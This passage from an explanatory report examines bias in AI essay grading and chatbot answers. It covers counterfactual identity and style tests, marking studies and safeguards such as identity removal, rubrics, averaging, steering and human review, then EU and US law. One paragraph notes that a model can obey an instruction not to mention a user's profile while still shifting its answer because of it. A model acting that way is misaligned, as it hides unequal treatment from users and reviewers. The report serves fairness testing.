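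If the model's and the markers' grades both have a standard deviation of one grade, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is about 0.90 in each group. Yet the model gives a fifth of Group B one grade lower than the markers do, and gives nobody in that group a higher one. Testers should therefore report the average signed error for each group alongside any measure of agreement.

Comparing the groups' QWKs can also mislead, because QWK falls when a group's grades are close together. In Gayed's results, exact agreement was slightly higher for German speakers than for Italian speakers (76.5% against 75.6%), but QWK was much lower (0.53 against 0.68). Only 1.4% of the German speakers' essays were in the low band, so pairing grades at random would have produced fewer large errors.

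### Grading the same work again

Recent models usually repeat their grades when they mark the same work again under controlled conditions. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on marking at three British universities, describes a test in which three models re-marked 100 psychology essays over five days at temperature zero. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. GPT-5.4's marks were still highly consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

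Grades vary more in an ordinary chat window. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 15 bioscience essays five times each, using a new chat each time. An essay's overall mark out of 100 typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The overall mark combines seven criteria, which averages out some of the noise. For one criterion, credibility, GPT-5.1's intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.50.

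How a teacher uses the chat can matter far more than this variation. When Kay and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 only the marking rubric, its marks for 50 essays averaged 3.6 points below those of human markers. When they submitted the essays one after another in a single chat, its marks averaged 7.3 points above. They did not analyze whether marks rose as the chat went on. If marks did rise, a student's grade would depend on when their essay was marked, and a teacher who marked one class before another could create a gap between the classes. Marking each essay in a separate chat avoids this.

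Repeatability can also change when a provider updates a model. Gayed cites a 2024 study by Pack and colleagues in which GPT-4's correlation with human scores fell between two dates. A school that tested its grader in September can't assume the results still hold in June.

### Agreement with human markers

Agreement varies too much between tasks for a general figure to be useful. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 65 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) make the same point about newer models marking physics in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They also distinguish the accuracy of marks from whether the marks rank students correctly.

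Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (August 2026) covered Kay and colleagues' study. The human markers gave the 50 essays an average of 66.1. The researchers tested both versions of ChatGPT with four prompting methods, and in seven of the eight setups ChatGPT's average was higher than the human markers', by up to 7.3 points. Six of those differences were statistically significant.

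The models' poor separation of strong essays from weak ones is more worrying than the headline result. Kay and colleagues estimate that a model would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked 50, and about 67 to one that a human marked 80. The study's design exaggerates this somewhat. Only one person marked each essay, and the researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of those marks, so some of the extreme marks were probably due to luck. A second human would also have given less extreme marks. But the original marks would have to be almost pure luck to explain why the models' scores differ so little.

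OpRaise found a milder form of this compression in 761 psychology essays. The models' marks had 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. The three models combined matched the human markers' degree class for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. At Cambridge, the model marks agreed with the human marks about as well as two human markers would be expected to agree. The differences between universities don't show that the models were unfair to Manchester Metropolitan students, because the assignments and marking practices also differed.

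Compressing marks toward the middle can create a gap between groups even if a model ignores identity. Suppose human markers give Group A an average of 70 and Group B an average of 60, and the model moves every mark halfway toward 65. The averages become 67.5 and 62.5, so the model appears to favor Group B by 5 points relative to the human markers. But it would give the same essay the same mark whoever wrote it, and a Group B student who deserved 80 would get only 72.5.

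Models may do better when they compare essays instead of giving marks. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, shows judges two pieces of writing and asks which is better. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) reports that the company's AI judges agree with human judges 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. A judge that only chooses the better piece also can't be too generous to everyone. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment and found that most came from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

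These results are encouraging, although the company has an interest in them. They don't show whether the judges are equally accurate for every group. If one comparison in ten involved pupils who are learning English, and AI judges agreed with people on only 60% of those but 85% of the rest, overall agreement would still be 82.5%.

### Changing only the description of the student

A counterfactual test needs no human grades, because the work stays the same. Melissa Warr and colleagues ran an early one, giving ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) identical student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Calling the student Black or White made no significant difference to the scores, but hinting at race through details such as the type of school did. The bias was more likely to appear when the description changed within a single chat.

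*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper from an April 2026 conference, put the cues in the work being graded. It used two versions of the same six math answers. In one, the student's family shopped at Whole Foods and went to violin recitals. In the other, they shopped at Dollar General and went to quinceañeras. Two of the six answers were wrong, so both versions should have scored 67%. Eight models graded each version 30 times.

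Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version 10.2 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it 2.1 points lower. GPT-4o mini scored it 1.0 point higher, which was not significant. The other five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, gave both versions a perfect score every time.

Those five models show no gap only because they missed both mistakes. A table that lists their bias as zero makes the least accurate graders look the fairest. A tester should first check that a model's score is close to the correct one, here 67%, and leave out models that fail this check.

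The gaps in the other models also call for caution, because one pair of worksheets, even graded 30 times, can't show how a model treats low-income students in general. The mention of a quinceañera suggests ethnicity as well as income. In the published example, the answer is "$23.03" in the Whole Foods version and "$23.0" in the Dollar General version. This may only be a misprint, but if the worksheets given to the models had the same difference, it was a reason to take off marks.

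### Changing only the writing style

The way students write can reveal their background. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative writing. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only the content and not to penalize grammar, style or nonstandard English.

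The table shows how many points the essays lost:

| Rewriting | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six essay penalties were significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. With a Holm correction across all 18 comparisons, that penalty and Qwen's penalty for grammar errors in essays would no longer be significant, but the other five would remain so.

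The largest effect size that Jadhav and colleagues report, 4.25, is so high because they divided the average penalty by the standard deviation of the penalties, not of the grades, and the penalties varied little. Llama took about 1.90 points off nearly every informal essay.

#### When style should count

Whether a style penalty is fair depends on what the grade is supposed to measure. A student who writes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" has solved the equation as well as one who writes "subtract 5 from both sides". Similarly, the way an author describes a program doesn't change whether it does what the task requires. In math and programming, graders should deduct marks for style only if it makes the reasoning impossible to follow.

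Style carries some of an essay's meaning. Connecting words show how one claim supports another, and a precise verb can make the difference between "causes" and "may contribute to". A test of English also measures grammar and vocabulary directly, while a history essay usually measures them little or not at all. Here the models did not follow their instructions, which ruled out any penalty for style. But part of the penalty could be fair if the informal versions had lost some precision, and Jadhav and colleagues did not have independent markers check that the content was the same.

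The easiest solution is to score language and content separately. Rewriting an essay informally can lower its language score but should not change its content score. The weight given to language then limits how much the overall grade can fall. If language counts for 20% of a grade out of 10, the limit is 2 points, and Llama's penalty of 1.90 would be close to it.

The good results in mathematics are limited evidence of fair grading, because the original answers were all correct and both models gave most of them near-perfect scores in any style. Markers have the most discretion when an answer contains a mistake, and the study can't show whether a model is less likely to give partial credit for such an answer when it is written in informal English. A better test would include answers with one wrong step.

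OpRaise suggests that the language of real essays also affects the marks current models give. The models gave slightly higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences, a wider vocabulary or more connections between ideas, while human marks had almost no relationship with these features. Students writing in a second language may therefore be at a disadvantage, though OpRaise did not compare them with native speakers.

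### Errors by group in real students' work

Tests on real essays capture everything that differs between groups, including how people write. But the essays also differ in quality, so the tester needs human grades or test results as a reference.

Gayed's TOEFL study is unusually large, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The offset in the table is how many standard deviations the model's scores for a group were above or below the average for essays that human raters placed in the same band.

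| First language | Same band as human raters | Medium essays in the right band | High essays in the right band | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 75.9% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Chinese | 78.5% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 79.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |

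The model's overall agreement was slightly higher for Japanese speakers than for German speakers. But it placed 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays in a lower band, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. This gap doesn't show up in overall agreement because the model also rarely placed Japanese speakers' medium-band essays in a higher band, which raised its agreement for that group.

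Within each band, essays by speakers of the four European languages in the study scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The mix of languages in the model's extra training doesn't explain this gap, because the training included about as many essays by Korean speakers as by Spanish speakers, and the two groups' scores were offset in opposite directions.

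Some of the gap may not be bias, because European writers' essays may have been nearer the top of each band. The public data give only the three bands, so this can't be checked directly, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain the whole gap. If the human scores in each group follow a bell curve, the shares of essays in each band imply a difference in human scores of about 0.01 points in the low band, 0.08 in the medium band and 0.15 in the high band. The model's scores differed by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30.

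Random errors by human raters can also create a gap. When two essays have the same human grade, the one from the group with the higher average is more likely to have been unlucky, and so to be better than its grade. The expected difference in quality is

(1 − reliability) × difference between the groups' average grades

where reliability is the share of the variance in human grades that reflects real quality. With averages of 70 and 60 and a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect grader would appear to favor the higher-scoring group by 3 points. In the TOEFL data, a reliability of 0.8 would add roughly 0.1 points to each band's gap. The two effects together could explain about half of the measured gap, or more in the high band. The rest may be a response to features of East Asian speakers' English that the human raters did not penalize.

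#### GPT-4 and similar models

*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared scoring errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for older and younger writers, in eight models including GPT-4. Seven showed little bias when scoring arguments and letters, but several models' errors differed between groups by up to 5% on commentaries and suggestions. The comparison by race can't reveal a bias against Black writers, because the non-Asian group combines their essays with those of White writers.

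In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to guess each essay writer's background and then score the essay. When it didn't answer "uncertain", it was right about the writer's gender 86–96% of the time and first-language background 75–87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had identified them correctly.

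This is consistent with a model that detects that a writer is learning English and scores the essay differently as a result. It could also happen without such detection, because essays with many signs of a second language are easier to identify but may also be harder to score accurately. Adding a false label about the writer's language background to the same essays would distinguish between the two explanations.

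#### UPchieve's test with math scores

In 2024, UPchieve, an American nonprofit that provides free online tutoring, published *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, which compared language models' estimates of students' test scores with their real scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read transcripts of tutoring sessions and estimated each student's score on STAR Math, a standardized test the student had taken within a week of the session. UPchieve found no significant racial difference in the gap between real and estimated scores.

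The study was too small to rule out large gaps. UPchieve collected 66 sessions, but judging by the degrees of freedom, its statistical tests covered only about 46, divided among five racial groups. With nine students per group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only gaps of about 1.3 standard deviations or more (2.80 × √(2/9)). UPchieve acknowledges that its confidence intervals were very wide and that an equivalence test would have suited the question better.

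The average gap was about 15% lower for students who were both Black and Hispanic or Latino than for White students. UPchieve had shifted all the gaps to make them positive, so this percentage is hard to interpret and can't be converted into test points.

A session on one topic may also poorly predict performance on a test that covers many. The models had no access to what students had drawn on the shared whiteboard. UPchieve's staff noticed that the models tended to accept students' claims to be bad at math, whether or not they were true. This could produce a gap between groups if modesty is more common in some cultures, but the study was too small to test this.

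### When the human grades are biased

Human grades are a fair standard only if the people who gave them were fair. Suppose essays from two groups both deserve an average of 70, but markers give Group B only 66. Three graders would look like this:

| Grader | Grades (A / B) | Error compared with markers (A / B) | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the markers | 70 / 66 | 0 / 0 | Fair |
| Takes 2 points off Group B | 70 / 68 | 0 / +2 | Favors Group B |
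| Grades on merit | 70 / 70 | 0 / +4 | Favors Group B most |

A school that chose a grader by its agreement with past marks would rank the only fair one last and choose the most biased one, which agrees perfectly because it preserves the markers' prejudice. For the same reason, the model's real gap is larger than Gayed measured if the TOEFL raters were too harsh on East Asian writers, and smaller if they were too lenient.

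In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator, Williamson (2026) warns that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a system's marks are valid. Models trained on human-marked answers can learn the markers' bias. A general-purpose model without that training does not learn bias this way, though it can still pick up bias from its other training text. If a teacher pastes graded essays into the prompt as examples, the model may also reproduce the bias of whoever marked them.

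Averaging several markers' grades for each essay reduces random errors but can't remove a prejudice the markers share. Agreement between markers is still worth checking, because if a gap appears only in essays where agreement was weak, the reference grades may be part of the problem. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, found no bias by gender, language or task overall, but it found small biases by language and task among essays where agreement between the human markers was weak.

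A tester can also measure the markers' bias directly by giving different markers the same essays with different names or labels, as in the experiment with photographs of students described earlier. The correction is then

model's real gap = gap compared with the markers + markers' own gap

In the table, the markers' own gap is −4. The grader that copies them has a gap of 0 relative to theirs, so its real gap is −4. The grader that works on merit has a gap of +4 relative to theirs, so its real gap is 0.

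Swapping labels won't reveal a prejudice against the writing itself, such as a dislike of a dialect. To test for that, the tester can have someone rewrite a sample of essays in standard English without changing the content, then ask markers who haven't seen the essays before to grade the content, with each marker seeing only one version of an essay. If the rewritten essays get higher content grades, the original human grades are too low to serve as the standard for that group.

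## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

A tester who finds a gap can try to close it by changing the text the model receives, the instructions and scoring rules, the model itself, or what people do with the result. Researchers have checked some of these safeguards by running the same test before and after applying them, but others are supported mostly by argument.

### Changing what the model receives

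The easiest safeguard is to leave identity out of the prompt. If a school deletes names and labels from its grading prompt, the model receives the same input for two students who hand in the same essay, and any difference between their grades is variation between runs.

However, everyone then gets the model's default treatment, which may not be good. In Tan and colleagues' study of essay feedback, the comments a model wrote when given no label resembled those for weak students. Giving the model the facts that the label was standing in for often works better. When Adamczyk and colleagues added average grades to their descriptions of students, the average gap for income labels fell from 0.31 to 0.08 points, even though the labels remained.

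Switching memory off removes stored notes and old conversations from the model's input. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT suggests that this changes the political slant of an answer by about 0.12 standard deviations, beyond run-to-run variation. The user then has to repeat useful facts, such as which course they are taking, and the service may still see their name and location. A teacher who grades in a chat window can get a similar effect by opening a new chat for each essay.

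#### What blind marking leaves in place

Blind marking hides the student's name and background from the marker, but the essay still shows the student's dialect, mistakes and style. Jadhav and colleagues' graders saw no name or label, yet they took points off essays written in informal language. A model can also infer some of the hidden background from the essay, as GPT-4o often did when researchers asked it to guess.

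Suppose a grader takes off 1.2 points when a label says the student is learning English and another 2 points for phrasing typical of learners. Blind marking removes the first penalty but not the second, so these students still lose 2 of the original 3.2 points. A test that swaps only the label would now show no gap.

A school could have one model rewrite every essay in standard English before another grades the content. This would hide much of the style, but the rewriting model might also repair a weak argument or lose a good one, so human markers would have to check a sample of the rewrites against the originals. The school would still need the originals to grade the language.

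#### Removing only what the answer does not need

Deleting every mention of a user's identity fails when the answer depends on it, as with a question about the military draft. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to detect when the answer depends on identity.

The researchers first tested whether a user's stated identity affects the information inside a model or only the answers it writes. They trained a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones using the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier was right 86–87% of the time whichever identity the user stated, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points. The information was apparently still in the model when it gave a worse answer, so changing the request might be enough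 to recover it.

The method works as follows:

1. A small language-processing model finds phrases that state an identity.
2. A language model judges whether removing each phrase would change the information needed to answer.
3. Another model deletes the irrelevant phrases or replaces them with a neutral word such as "individual", and the chatbot answers the rewritten request.
4. As an option, the chatbot adapts the style of that answer to the user. A final check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one.

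For example, one user says they are a high school student and asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method removes the remark about school and keeps "Jewish males".

Zhang and colleagues tested the first three steps with 18 identities, including "PhD", "Muslim", "unemployed" and "senior citizen", on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. Their measure of bias is the average distance between the score for each identity and the mean score for all 18. The table averages their results over the three models, in percentage points:

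| Test | No safeguard | Told to ignore identity | Irrelevant identity removed | Reduction from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 77% |
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 1.79 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 89% |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 73% |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 57% |

After the rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B was about as accurate as when the prompt had never mentioned an identity. It scored 80.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 80.3%, and 50.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 51.0%.

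The 89% reduction on MMLU-Pro comes mostly from one model, gpt-oss, which had a bias of 4.48 points with no safeguard. The other two models had about half a point or less. Excluding gpt-oss, the reduction is 59%. Zhang and colleagues report an overall average of 77%, but the plain average over the twelve combinations of model and test is 69%.

Most of the original gaps were also small. Llama's bias on TruthfulQA fell from 0.89 to 0.15 points, or from about seven questions in 800 to about one. These users stated an identity in a few words, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would repair a loss as large as the 26 points that a full biography caused for one user of Claude 3 Opus. Some of the original variation may also have been ordinary sensitivity to wording, since any 18 different sentences will shift a model's answers a little. Reducing that variation still helps users, but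 it isn't a reduction in prejudice.

The method needs at least two extra model calls per request. It can also misjudge which details matter, though people who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with 98.8% of its decisions. In one error, it removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. In another, it kept the user's remark about working full time because the question was about working hours. Errors may be more common in medical or legal questions, where identity matters more often. The method also misses any identity that the user reveals only through style, preferences or earlier messages.

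The optional last step adapts an answer that the model has already written without the user's identity. Zhang and colleagues asked for answers suited to a high school student or someone with a PhD, and measured the difference in reading level. A plain instruction to adapt the style widened that difference but also increased bias on two of the three tests. Adapting the answer afterward also changed the reading level substantially, but it kept bias low.

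#### Rewriting the whole request

Zhong and colleagues tested a blunter form of rewriting called prompt neutralization, in which a model removes demographic terms and signs of style before the request reaches the chatbot. When they combined this with generating several rewordings of each request, the largest divergence between two groups' responses fell from 0.28 to 0.22, and many others fell to 0.17 or below.

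Reducing the largest gap by about a fifth is modest, and the groups' responses become more alike partly because the neutralized requests contain less information. The neutralization does not check whether a detail is relevant, so it turns "Jewish physicist" into "physicist" even in a passage about that physicist. If the passage explains why the physicist left Germany in 1933, the neutralization has removed the main fact.

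Rewriting a request in a different style also changes what the user said. A model that handles a dialect too poorly to answer in it may misinterpret it when rewriting, and the user won't see the mistake. It is safer to show the user the rewritten request, or to answer both versions and check whether the answers agree on the facts.

### Instructions and scoring rules

A one-sentence instruction to ignore identity sometimes reduces bias. In the table above, it reduced bias on MMLU-Pro by 73% on average, but by only 2% excluding gpt-oss. The instruction increased bias in five of the twelve combinations of model and test.

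Small changes in how users mention themselves also matter. Zhang and colleagues took three remarks from real conversations and measured how far each one moved Llama's accuracy from its level with no remark:

| Remark | No safeguard | Told to ignore identity | Irrelevant identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as an intern | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Born in 1985 | 2.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Being a father | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

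A developer who had tested only the second remark would have concluded that the instruction solves the problem.

OpenAI uses an instruction of this kind for ChatGPT's custom instructions. Eloundou and colleagues published the text, which tells the model that the user's profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and to acknowledge it only when a request directly relates to it. A model can obey this by never mentioning the profile and still change its answer because of it. Such an instruction can therefore make a bias harder for the user to notice.

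*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the hiring study mentioned earlier, found that instructions against bias stopped working when prompts became more realistic. Adding details such as a company's culture and a limit on how many candidates to accept produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favor of Black and female candidates. Testers should therefore use the real service's full prompt, because an instruction that works in a short test prompt may fail in the full one.

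#### Rubrics and evidence

A fixed rubric lists the criteria and defines what earns each score. This leaves less room for a general impression of the student to affect the score, and it lets a tester see which criterion produces a gap. A rubric won't help if a criterion is vague. In Kay and colleagues' marking study, GPT-5.1 had a rubric, but its scores for "credibility" still varied a lot from run to run. A grader may also fail to follow instructions about what to reward, as Jadhav and colleagues' graders did when they penalized style.

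A school can also require the grader to quote a passage from the essay for every point it deducts. A teacher can then check the deduction, and a student has something specific to challenge. But these quotes can hide unequal treatment, because nearly every essay contains some real flaw. A grader could quote a comma error in essays labeled as written by English learners and overlook the same error in others, and each deduction would look correct by itself. To catch this, the tester has to compare the flaws the grader quotes for the same essay with and without the label.

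#### Why averaging does not remove a gap

Schools sometimes grade an essay several times and use the average. Suppose the true grade is T, a label lowers grades by b points, and each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The average of R runs is then

average grade = T − b + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√R

More runs shrink the noise, but b has no R in it. Take the grader from the earlier worked example, with b = 1.2 and σ = 4:

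| Runs averaged | Average loss from the label | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that the labeled version gets the lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 58% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 25 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 98% |

Averaging grades over many runs is worthwhile because it protects students from an unlucky run, but it also makes the penalty for labeled students more regular. Luck often hides the penalty in a single run, but with 100 runs, nearly every labeled student gets a lower grade than they would have without the label.

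Majority voting, used for yes-or-no decisions, can even widen a gap. If one run passes an essay with probability p, a majority of five runs passes it with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Essay | One run (without / with label) | Gap | Majority of five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 90% / 80% | 10 points | 99% / 94% | 5 points |
| Borderline | 55% / 45% | 10 points | 59% / 41% | 19 points |

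Voting pushes each decision toward the result that was already more likely. This helps students whose work is clearly good but hurts those for whom the label has made the wrong result more likely.

Zhong and colleagues' version of majority voting takes its votes from rewordings of the request instead of repeated runs of the same text. If a group's way of writing causes the gap, rewording can weaken its effect. In their income prediction task, the largest divergence fell from 0.16 to about 0.09. The groups' answers became more alike, but this could also happen if the better answers got worse, so testers should also report each group's accuracy after voting. Rewording also can't remove a label that every version repeats.

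### Changing the model

A developer can retrain a model to reduce gaps, which users and schools can rarely do. The best evidence that this works comes from the study of ChatGPT users' names. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model is trained to produce responses that score well. Harmful gender stereotypes became roughly 3 to 12 times less common. A line fitted to the results for 19 tasks has a slope of 0.21, meaning that rates fell to about a fifth of their earlier level.

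In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony each ask "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer to Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterward, both users got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

This example suggests that part of the improvement came from better answers in general, since a model that does the division correctly does not need to mention infants. Such improvement still benefits users, but it may help less with stories and advice, which have no single right answer. The result also covers only gender stereotypes linked to names, as judged by GPT-4o. Other late changes to the models may have contributed to it.

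A model's hidden bias can also grow while its open bias shrinks, as in the *Nature* study of dialect prejudice. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun and colleagues, 2025, cited in Zhang and colleagues) states in its subtitle that alignment "increases implicit bias by reducing awareness of race".

#### Training on matched pairs

A developer can also train directly for equal treatment. The training data contain pairs of requests that differ only in an identity cue, and the developer penalizes the model when its responses differ:

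total loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance between the two responses

The weight λ controls how much equal treatment counts relative to everything else the model is learning. The gap remains if λ is too low, but if it is too high, the model may give both users an equally vague answer or ignore identity even where it matters. Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmark of difference awareness can detect when a model ignores identity in this way.

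Training on one cue may also fail to change how a model responds to others, since Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group can have quite different effects. A model trained on pairs of names could still treat people who write in African American Vernacular English differently. Zhang and colleagues object that retraining a model takes many labeled examples and careful work, and that customers can't retrain a closed commercial model.

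#### Adjusting internal representations

The hiring study avoided retraining by changing the model's activations while it was reading a résumé. Activations are long lists of numbers, and a direction in the space of those lists can correspond to race or gender. In simplified form, the edit is

h′ = h − (h·v − m)v

where h is the activation, v is the direction (with length 1), h·v is how far the activation extends along it, and m is a neutral value. If résumés with one group's names have a value of 5 along the direction, those with another group's names have a value of 1, and m is 3, both end up at 3. The rest of the activation stays the same.

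This reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them, while largely preserving the models' other abilities. It also worked in the realistic prompts where instructions had failed. These results are strong, but they cover only hiring decisions, race and gender. A school would need a separate direction for language background or disability, and either an open model or a provider willing to make the edit. Removing the direction everywhere would also cause errors when a student's question depends on that characteristic.

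Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove bias from a general-purpose model altogether, because its uses conflict. They give the example of a model trained to avoid racist language, which might no longer be able to help find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house.

### Human review and appeals

Many schools plan to have a teacher approve each grade, but this protects students only if the teacher sometimes disagrees. People tend to rely too much on automated advice (automation bias), and a teacher with 120 essays to approve has little time to question each grade. Raman and colleagues point out that people who use AI output in policing or hiring differ in how skeptical they are and how much freedom they have to depart from it, so the same model can have different effects in two offices.

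A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a reviewer's final grade is a weighted average:

final grade = w × model's grade + (1 − w) × reviewer's own judgment

If the model marks Group B 4 points too low, and a reviewer whose own judgment is fair gives the model's mark a weight (w) of 0.75, Group B still loses 3 points. If the school reviews only one essay in five, chosen at random, the average loss is 3.8 points.

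A school can measure w by giving different reviewers the same essays, with the displayed model grade randomly raised or lowered by 5 points. The raised and lowered grades are 10 points apart, so if the reviewers' final grades differ by 7.5 points on average, w is 0.75. The school should tell reviewers in advance that such checks take place, and use old essays so that no student receives an altered grade.

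Reviewers who grade an essay before they see the model's grade can't copy it. This takes as much work as ordinary marking, so a school may do it only for a random sample and for grades near a pass mark. Larger disagreements between the reviewer and the model should be checked again, although the model may be right, as it often was at No More Marking. Reviewers also shouldn't see the student's name or label.

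Appeals correct grading mistakes only for the students who appeal. Suppose a model wrongly fails 10% of students in each of two groups, A and B. If 30% of the wrongly failed students in Group A appeal but only 10% in Group B do, and every appeal succeeds, the error rate falls to 7% in Group A and 9% in Group B, which creates a gap between the groups. Students who know the system or have confident parents may be more likely to appeal. A school should therefore record who appeals and who wins. When an appeal reveals a fault in the grader, the school should regrade every student the fault could have affected.

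### Disclosure and tests before purchase

A school can't test for a cue if it doesn't know the model receives it. Raman and colleagues propose that organizations that build services on AI models disclose how they personalize responses, what the service is used for, and which groups its users belong to. The public would learn what kind of personalization a service uses, and each user could see the details about themselves. The companies that supply the models would disclose who uses them and in what fields, so that investigators could trace a fault to the model or to the product built on it.

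Nobody has measured how much this proposal would narrow gaps. Raman and colleagues cite cases in which published audits led organizations to change or suspend a system, including one for predictive policing, but they accept that transparency doesn't guarantee a remedy. Collecting group labels also has risks. A leaked list of students who are gay or not citizens could harm them, so Raman and colleagues recommend collecting as little of this data as possible and keeping it separate from other records.

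They also classify tests by when they happen, what data they use and who runs them:

| | Invented data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, by the organization | Benchmarks | Past records |
| Before release, by outsiders | Rewards for finding faults | Compliance audits |
| After release, by the organization | Simulations | Random comparisons of two versions |
| After release, by outsiders | Public attempts to provoke failures | Incident reports |

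A vendor's benchmark fills only one of these eight cells. Before buying a grading tool, a school can fill another by running the tool on its own past essays, with and without the labels in its student records. The school should also ask the vendor for the full text the model receives, including anything the learning platform adds, and for results by group with uncertainty intervals. The contract should let the school repeat the test and require notice before the vendor changes the model or the prompt, since the school may otherwise end up using a different product from the one it tested.

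### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses in education, reproduced by Limante (2026), covers systems intended to decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Systems that evaluate learning outcomes count even when their purpose is to steer a student's learning, so the category can include some tutoring tools as well as exam graders.

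The rules for these high-risk uses are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, amended the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the main dates are now as follows:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education institutions | February 2, 2025 |
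| Most of the Act's general rules | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as education | December 2, 2027 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use and confirms that the ban on emotion recognition already applies. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system also applies now. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment did not postpone this duty. Providers and the organizations that use their systems must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amended text no longer requires them to ensure a particular level of understanding.

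From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to look for, prevent and correct biases in their data that could lead to discrimination. They have little official guidance on how to do this. European Parliament Research reports that only one of the planned technical standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

The amendment also affects how a school may test. It allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterward. A counterfactual test with invented names doesn't need sensitive data, so it should come first. Comparing error rates by ethnicity in real students' work may need such data. Under the European Union text, this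 permission does not oblige anyone to carry out such a test.

Students will gain a right to an explanation. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, describes it as a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects a person. Because the right covers only high-risk systems, students probably can't rely on it for grades before December 2027. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 already prohibits direct and indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin in education, whether it comes from a person or a program.

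In the United States, the main federal duties come from civil rights laws that are decades older than chatbots. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes public schools and most universities. Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability. These duties still apply when a school leaves a decision to software.

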